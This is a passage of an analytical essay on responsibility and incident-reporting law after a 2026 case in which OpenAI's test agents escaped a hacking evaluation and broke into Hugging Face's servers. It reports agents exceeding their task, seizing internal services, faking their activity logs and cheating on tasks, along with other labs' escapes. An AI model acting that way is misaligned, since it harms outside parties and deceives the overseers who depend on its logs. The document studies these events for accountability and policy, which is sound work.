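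Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. It includes attributing an act to someone, asking them to answer for it and holding them to account, and one of these can still apply when another does not. This is convincing for answering and accounting but less so for blame, because someone can owe an explanation without deserving resentment.

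Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also separate several kinds of responsibility, but they think that AI can open a gap in each:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame, because nobody intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot give the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system produced.
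- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private contractor controls the software behind a decision about welfare benefits.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

The last of these fits OpenAI best. Its habit of treating misalignment as a research matter may have kept staff from seeing it as a danger they had to stop. This may partly excuse a junior researcher, but not the organisation, which decides what its staff treat as their job.

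### The wish to punish somebody

John Danaher thinks the hardest gap to close concerns punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, he argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. He cites evidence that every known society punishes, that people will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they adjust the punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems. As robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots or their makers. If neither deserves it, there is no one they can properly punish.

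Compensation can come from an insurance fund or from a company that did nothing wrong, but deserved punishment cannot be transferred in this way. Danaher also thinks that intent, recklessness or gross negligence would justify retribution, but ordinary carelessness would not.

Both kinds of demand appeared after the July break-in. In the forum discussion *Should OpenAI's rogue agent be punished?*, one participant proposed confiscating OpenAI's chips and introducing "habeas corpus for robots", while another doubted that a model could truthfully describe its past intentions. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* calls for prosecuting executives, since software can't be prosecuted.

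Danaher's argument depends on the claim that the makers do not deserve punishment, which has to be judged case by case. He has since become less worried, and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. This might apply to a hospital rationing ventilators. Nobody at OpenAI faced such a choice, because stopping an internal test would have harmed no one.

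### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Suppose a lorry driver runs over a child who has dashed into the road, and he could not have prevented it. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this example to describe what he called agent-regret. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, because he hit the child, and he may want to make amends. His friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and gave it no more thought.

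Someone who causes harm can properly feel regret for it even when they are not to blame, which philosophers call agent-regret. An engineer whose AI agent broke into a stranger's servers despite every precaution could reasonably feel this regret and want to help repair the damage. A company has no feelings, but it can take on the duties that such an engineer would feel bound by.

Some philosophers think that people can choose to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give Sparrow the responsible person he asks for, and the volunteer could hardly complain of unfairness. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. If a company paid a retired general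 to accept punishment for its agents' future crimes, we would think the general was a scapegoat.

Kiener's earlier paper, *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), offers a more modest version. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm, before or after it happens, though he rejects the idea of volunteering for blame and punishment. A chief executive who says "this is ours to answer for" would then owe the victims a response they could not otherwise have demanded, much as a promise creates a new duty.

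Expressing sorrow without accepting blame is attractive when nobody was at fault, but it can be a way of avoiding the question of fault when somebody was. A careless driver who speaks only of his sorrow at a terrible accident has left out the most important part, which is that he was careless.

### The engineer on call

People who want a culprit and cannot easily find one may blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

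In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company, although Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The driver was at fault, but she was also the last protection left after her employer had removed another.

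OpenAI's on-call staff were in a somewhat similar position on 27 June, when they advised that there was no need to stop the hacking test. How much blame an engineer in that position deserves depends partly on what she knew, whether she could stop the run, and who had set the conditions under which she had to decide.

She knew only some of the relevant facts. Her advice mattered, so she had some control. But other people had removed the protections, chosen the tasks and decided which behaviour OpenAI monitored, and the 30-minute rule for severe alerts did not exist yet.

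In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. He argues that it should have reconsidered whether to continue each time the agents gained a new capability. An alert engineer might have done this unprompted, but a company that wants its staff to do it reliably has to tell them to and give them the authority to stop the test.

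The engineer therefore deserves mild criticism for a poor judgment, but treating her as the main culprit would make her a moral crumple zone. The same defence does not apply to the staff who restarted the test on 7 July, because they had more authority, more information and time to think.

### The dispute over "rogue" and "misaligned"

Blame can also shift from people to the machine, and some critics think the usual vocabulary encourages this. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They write that a model's outputs do not reflect any independent intent, knowledge or agency, and are simply the result of human processes and decisions. They accept that an agent can carry out a long series of actions without approval, but note that people at OpenAI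 set its goals and limits.

Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar have also written a Princeton report that analyses the break-in in terms of "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which companies can be held accountable. Under this approach, an investigator examines an agent roughly as a factory inspector examines a boiler, checking whether the safeguards worked and who ignored the warnings rather than what the agent intended.

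Nguyen and colleagues worry that if investigators begin by asking why a model behaved as it did, the incident will look novel and mysterious, which could help the company defend itself. Investigators who begin with management would find what the researchers describe as a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from the first sighting of the message board in May to the final shutdown on 29 July.

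A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the phrase "going rogue" is convenient for the companies, because the public will hold humans less responsible if it believes that agents act autonomously. Jurgen Gravestein points out that nobody calls a toaster misaligned when it catches fire. ITWeb argues that the July agents were much less independent than "rogue" suggests, since they had no money and other people paid for every machine they used.

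Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the break-in as the first cyberattack that AI "conceived, designed, and executed". She writes that developers had long expected something like it and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent it. If she is right, the break-in had a cause that better management might not have removed, and a list of management failures leaves it out.

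According to ITWeb, some agents said that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while a few refused. The same human decisions therefore led to different behaviour, which is evidence that the models' conduct needs a separate explanation. Similar incidents happened under other operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 15 of 17 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. This suggests that the choice of model matters, although the comparison means little without the number of runs for each model.

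Nguyen and colleagues could rightly answer that training a model is also a human decision, but OpenAI did not choose everything its training produced. The training sometimes rewarded cheating, though no one had decided to teach it. Gravestein's comparison to a toaster has the same problem. A repairer can usually find the faulty part in a toaster, but calling a model a faulty product does not identify what to fix.

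Nguyen and colleagues also claim that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this claim, since its ordinary protections sharply reduced attacks on systems outside the task but did not eliminate them. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes two strands of safety research, one on making systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend and another on controlling them from outside. Nguyen and colleagues focus mostly on failures of outside control, while Toner worries that neither strand is good enough yet.

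The two sides conflict less than they appear to, because explaining the cause of harm does not excuse anyone. Engineers can study how a crack spread through a bridge without forgiving the company that skipped the inspections. Toner's account may even make OpenAI's position worse. A developer that expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it cannot claim surprise, and has to justify running the test at all. "Misaligned" is still a useful word for a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as long as nobody thinks it settles who is to blame. "Rogue" has no comparable use, and it suggests that the agent turned against innocent people.

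### The break-in as a first incident

How much of the responsibility gap remains depends on what people knew. Suppose nothing had gone wrong in May or June, and the July break-in was the first sign of trouble at OpenAI.

OpenAI would still have had general reasons to be careful. The Institute for Law & AI notes that METR had reported, a few months before the break-in, that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while".

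Even without the last of these, a careful developer could have foreseen that agents given very hard hacking tasks might look for a way round them. It would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of them would cooperate, find unknown flaws in the software around them and break into another company. OpenAI would deserve some blame for running the test without its usual protections. But this would be ordinary carelessness with an unusually bad result, which is much less than Danaher requires for punishment, and most of the gap would remain.

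Now suppose that OpenAI had also kept those protections, removed the tasks that no model had ever solved and monitored the agents' reasoning, and that the agents had got out anyway. If it was reasonable to run such tests at all, nobody would deserve blame, and Matthias's gap would be complete. The company would still owe Hugging Face an explanation and help, for the reasons Williams and Kiener give. The agents are equally autonomous in both versions, so the difference in the size of the gap comes from how much care people took.

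### The break-in with the known warnings

OpenAI's security staff had good reason by 7 July to expect another attempt to break out, and they could have prevented it by leaving the test switched off. The people who restarted the test therefore had the control and foresight that defenders of a responsibility gap say they lacked, which largely closes the gap for that decision.

Some responsibility remains with particular individuals. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, but ignorance can excuse someone only if it is not their own fault. Someone in charge of responding to a full compromise could be expected to ask what the agents had been doing with the service. The leaders deserve some blame for not finding out, and the organisation deserves some for not telling them.

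More of Danaher's retribution gap remains. The staff made repairs before they restarted, which suggests that they cared about the danger but underestimated it. That looks like negligence, perhaps serious negligence. It would be recklessness if someone realised that the agents would probably find another way out and approved the restart anyway. To justify punishing a particular person, an investigator would need to show what that person knew on 7 July.

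## Reporting an incident to victims and authorities

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in without help from OpenAI. Its staff stopped the intrusion, began to reconstruct it and described it publicly on 16 July, three days after it ended. They could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. The programmer Simon Willison quotes their statement that the language model behind it was "still not known".

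OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company seems to have suspected yet that the intruder was OpenAI's.

The connection between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in emerged on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account that held those files and the network name of one of OpenAI's internal services. These matches made coincidence very unlikely, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

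Learning the source of an attack changes what the victim has to do. An unknown attacker might sell the stolen data or come back, so Hugging Face had to prepare for both. OpenAI could stop the agents, say what they had been looking for and supply records that Hugging Face didn't have.

On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and that it would notify the owners of the services directly. The account holders might then find out only if the services told them.

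### Why the legal duty falls on the victim

Most places already have laws about telling people that a hacker has taken their data. California requires a business that owns or licenses personal information to notify the residents affected. Since January 2026, it has usually had to do so within 30 days of discovering the breach. A company that only stores the data for someone else must tell the owner. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation in control of personal data normally has 72 hours to notify a regulator, and must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high.

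Data breach notification laws generally require the organization or person that held the data, rather than the attacker, to report the breach. The holder had a duty to keep the data safe, and knows whose data it was and how to reach them. The attacker is usually a criminal, so ordering them to notify the victims would be pointless.

An AI developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems is an unusual attacker, because it is easy to identify and find, keeps logs, and would probably obey a duty to report. But legislators did not write breach-notification laws for such a company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that AI developers face no public-disclosure duty comparable to the one California places on hacked companies. Even the hacked company's duty depends on what the intruder took. OpenAI's agents were mostly looking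 for test material, and if they took no personal information from Hugging Face, the breach laws may not have required anyone to report the incident.

When someone finds a flaw in another company's software, the settled custom is to tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair. OpenAI did this in July, reporting the flaw in JFrog's software the day after its responders investigated the compromise. There is no equally settled custom for telling an outside party that a developer's AI agent has been inside their systems.

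### How long notice took

| Case | Act | Operator's discovery | Notice to victim | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | About 3 to 4 months from the earliest act to disclosure |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face users' tokens | 13 and 26 May | Unclear | Unclear | 26 August | 105 and 92 days from act to disclosure |
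| OpenAI: German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | Early September, by Reuters | More than 3 months from act to disclosure |
| OpenAI: Medicare | June | August | 10 September | Unclear | 32 to 91 days from act to discovery; 10 to 40 more to notice |
| OpenAI: four cases published in October | June | August or September for three of them | Unclear | October | About 3 to 5 months from act to disclosure |
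| OpenAI: Modal customer's application | 9 July | Unclear | Unclear | 28 July | 19 days from act to disclosure |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 7 days from the end of the break-in to discovery; notice the same day |
| Meta's model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August | Unknown |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Unclear | September | Unclear | September | Unknown |
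| Google's model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By late September, after a press report | Unknown |

How quickly a company discovers an act by one of its agents depends mainly on how well it monitors them. After that, any delay in reporting the act is the company's decision. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was slow to notice but told the victim on the day it made the connection.

It did worse in a case involving Medicare, a government health-insurance programme. The agent acted in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government heard on 10 September. If OpenAI found out at the very end of August, it took ten days to pass the news on, which might be enough time to confirm what had happened. If it found out at the beginning, it took 40. That would be hard to justify, because a first warning needs to say little more than which system the agent reached and when. (One of the four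 cases that OpenAI published in October also involved health data on a government website in June, so the table may count one event twice.)

Some cases became public only because journalists found them. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and Google confirmed its own case after a press report. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes, KQED warned that other developers might have had escapes they hadn't disclosed. Meta and Google each disclosed one within about two months.

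For most of the cases in the table, the public cannot tell when the victim learned of the incident, or whether it learned before everyone else did. A company that wanted credit for prompt notice could publish the date it gave notice without revealing anything about the victim.

### What California requires

California was the first American state to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" developers, which have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both criteria, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

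A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or copies them, without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
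- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

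The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

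Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file these reports. The reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, but Cal OES may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victim. Even if OpenAI had filed a perfect report on the day it discovered the break-in, Hugging Face might still not have known who had attacked it.

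### Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies

The category for loss of control does not cover the July break-in, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, even though OpenAI's models escaped its control, got onto the internet and attacked a stranger. Legislators chose this limit. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

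For the same reason, the category for stolen weights doesn't cover the incident. The category for catastrophic harm doesn't cover it either, because an intrusion into some servers and five customer datasets does far less than a billion dollars of damage.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that each element of deception is uncertain.

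The first question is whether the models deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might just have used every available means to solve the task, and pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Mission Local has since reported that, according to METR's review in late August, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception of OpenAI's staff, who would have read the logs. A reporting duty that depended on a machine's intentions would be almost impossible to apply, even if one could argue that deception requires intent.

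SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category of reportable incidents, and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". It probably does not apply to OpenAI's test, which was designed to find out whether the models could exploit flaws in software, not whether they would fake logs or attack another company. Some accounts describe the exception as broader than it is. KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes all the law's reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation.

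The hardest element to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries shows this, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to the risk of disaster. Their reading is reasonable, but there is also a good argument that the July incident did show it. SB 53 lists both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control as routes to catastrophe. The models did both, against a company's live systems, and OpenAI called the result unprecedented. Short of an actual catastrophe, it is hard to think of better evidence that the risk had grown.

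The break-in arguably qualified, though a court could easily disagree. A cautious company would have reported it anyway, since the report only has to be a short statement. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its 15 days to report would have ended on 4 August.

State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke more than two weeks before METR published its finding about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves unclear which element of the definition the hack did not meet.

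### Whether OpenAI filed a report

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and Snow's testimony suggests that the state did not think the company had to. These reports are confidential, however, so OpenAI could have filed one, perhaps voluntarily.

KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, without identifying them or saying when. At the end of July, it was also unclear whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

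From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the details will be anonymised and combined, so the summary may not show whether companies are complying with SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

Authorities that rely on public statements can easily get the facts wrong. When 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the break-in, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the company had "released" an experimental model. The breach came from an internal test, and OpenAI had never intended to release the research model behind most of it. A prompt report to the states could have prevented that mistake.

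### New York and other American proposals

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of the 2026 cases. Arnold and Llerena write that the act and Illinois's SB 315 both define a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does. The July break-in would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states.

New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in its reporting deadline, which is 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A copy of the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also lists a 24-hour limit where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Davis Polk says reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, and that both a new office there and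 the attorney general will be able to enforce parts of the law against large developers. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

How strict a 72-hour reporting deadline is depends on when it starts. Engadget describes the 72 hours as running from the incident. But *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description, from before the final amendments, in which they run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under that version, a company could spend a month deciding whether its model was deceptive before the 72 hours began. In the Hugging Face break-in, even if the 72 hours had started at discovery, they would not have ended until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly.

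New York asks for little more detail than California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short statement, and whether the incident involved internal use.

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would also set a 72-hour deadline. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. If Congress passed it in that form, developers would have to report some escapes that SB 53 does not require them to report.

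### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

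The act leaves "undue delay" vague, so a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supplies deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained this power only on 2 August 2026.

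Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority that supervises the product within 15 days. The deadline is shortened to 10 days if someone has died and to 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Member states set the penalties. Article 73 does not apply to the July break-in because it arose from an internal hacking test, not from a high-risk system on the market.

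Article 55 comes closer to covering the break-in. The break-in fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach well, although the Code's drafters may have been thinking mainly of attacks on developers. The five-day reporting deadline, counted from 20 July, would have been 25 July. The break-in fits the act's own definition of a serious incident less well, because the harm to property was limited and the agents would have infringed fundamental rights only if they had reached personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

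The larger obstacle is the act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the damage. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had planned for its models to stay contained.

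There are two reasons the exemption might not apply. First, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part, and agents running on it copied private test data out of Hugging Face. If OpenAI had already released it in the EU, the exemption would be harder to apply to it. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat later versions trained from the same large initial training run as part of one model's lifecycle, whether or not the developer sells each of them. A research version of a model on sale might therefore fall outside the exemption too. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the research model shares an initial training run with any of its products.

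Developers test their strongest models with the fewest safeguards, so under the exemption the riskiest activity need not be reported until a product reaches customers. The exemption is meant to keep regulators out of ordinary laboratory work, but that purpose has little force once a model being tested has broken into somebody else's servers.

### Reporting attacks on critical infrastructure

The United States also has a general law on reporting cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health and information technology to tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, about a substantial attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If a company doesn't report, CISA can issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to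 enforce it in court. These requirements take effect only after CISA issues a final rule, which the agency postponed in 2025 to May 2026.

Like the breach laws, this law requires the victim to report. Hugging Face might have to report a similar attack if CISA's rule covers a company of its size and kind, since the agents gained extensive control over its live systems. OpenAI would not have to report as the source of the attack, but it might have to as a victim, because its agents also took over parts of its own research network. Congress presumably did not consider whether a company can be attacked "without lawful authority" by software it started itself.

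| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; a suitable authority in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation | Arguably, as deception; the state says no |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not in force; same doubts |
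| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Doubtful for the research model; possible for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority | Set by member states | No |
| Critical-infrastructure law (US) | Substantial attack on a covered company | 72 hours | CISA | Subpoena and court enforcement | Possibly, but for the victim to report |

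### Whether developers should report near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Hugging Face break-in was a real intrusion on an outside party, so it does not qualify, but OpenAI had several near misses in the weeks before. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. None of these events harmed an outsider in a way covered by the laws above.

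If OpenAI had been required to report the May discovery within 15 days, the state would have known by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Under the same limit, a report on the July takeover would have arrived on 20 July, a week too late. Under a 72-hour limit, it would have arrived on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The deadline therefore matters much less if companies must report early signs of trouble.

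A report would not by itself have stopped the agents. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports and allows it to pass them on, but does not give it the power to halt a test. A report would more likely have helped inside OpenAI, because somebody would have had to write down what the agents were doing and explain why it mattered. The leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July might then have known about the message board.

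Arnold and Llerena criticize present laws for making a developer decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it must report an incident. They argue that a report should help people answer those questions. They also point out that an incident with dozens of deaths would become known without a report. They would require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals an advanced ability in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. The report would have to contain far more than a short statement, including how the company detected the event and whether anything similar had happened before.

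That last question would have been a good one to ask OpenAI in July.

California came close to such a rule in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the July incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's wording supports him. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

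The main objection to reporting near misses is that there are so many. OpenAI has counted more than 80 losses of control in tests, and a small state office could be overwhelmed by reports of minor incidents, such as an agent looking up an answer. If only the companies that search for incidents have to report them, the requirement also risks punishing honesty and giving companies a reason not to search. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with SB 53's requirement that large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. A law that requires a summary but sets no minimum standard for the assessment rewards companies for looking less carefully.

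Aviation has dealt with both problems for decades. American pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. Accidents and serious incidents go to investigators separately. AI developers could likewise report some events at once and the rest in periodic, anonymised batches, as Arnold and Llerena also suggest.

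An incident belongs in the urgent group if an agent escapes its containment onto the internet, enters an outsider's system or takes administrator control of the developer's system, even if no one is harmed. A company can recognise these events without a theory of deception, and there should be few of them if containment works. Failed attempts can wait for the quarterly batch.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now also supports wider duties. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would help with discovery, the slowest step at Hugging Face, but a company could monitor its agents closely and still tell nobody what it found. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.,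 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls on California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### What happened when Cruise left something out

A company can report an incident on time and still leave out the most important fact. The best-known example is Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Nobody at Cruise had ordered this. If Cruise had described the whole event, much of the public discussion might have been about the human driver, who caused the first collision and fled.

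Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company did not mention it in its written reports to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. In meetings with officials, Cruise's representatives tried to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody told the officials what they might have missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part before the taxi moved off again.

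Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them. Even if it were entirely right, this finding would not excuse Cruise. Keeping quiet about a serious problem misleads people even if nobody planned to deceive them and they could have discovered the problem themselves.

The sanctions followed over the next 13 months:

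- On 24 October 2023 the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing both safety and misrepresentation.
- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.
- In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution.

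The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for General Motors. Losing the permits was much worse, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in the state where it had built its business. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, though it also gave cost and competition as reasons.

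An AI developer has less to fear than Cruise did, because it needs no permit to run an internal test and so has none for an agency to suspend. Regulators could punish Cruise for its omissions because it already had a clear duty to report the crash, whereas it is arguable whether OpenAI had any duty to report the break-in. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

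SB 53 also does little to prevent the kind of omission that ruined Cruise. OpenAI's first public account of the break-in did not mention the alert of 27 June or the takeover that its staff found on 5 July, and the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires could have omitted them too. OpenAI called that account preliminary and published both facts five weeks later. If it had filed a report with the state in July and learned more in August, a correction would have been optional, because under SB 53 a company "may" send one. Changing "may" to "must" would put very little burden on an honest company.

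## Investigating what happened

Investigators of an incident like the July break-in have to establish the order of events, what caused them, what people knew at each stage, and whether the safeguards were adequate for the risk. The operator holds nearly all the evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did on its own servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning, the training records, the security alerts and its staff's internal messages. Outsiders can see these only if OpenAI lets them or the law requires it to.

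### The METR and Redwood Research review

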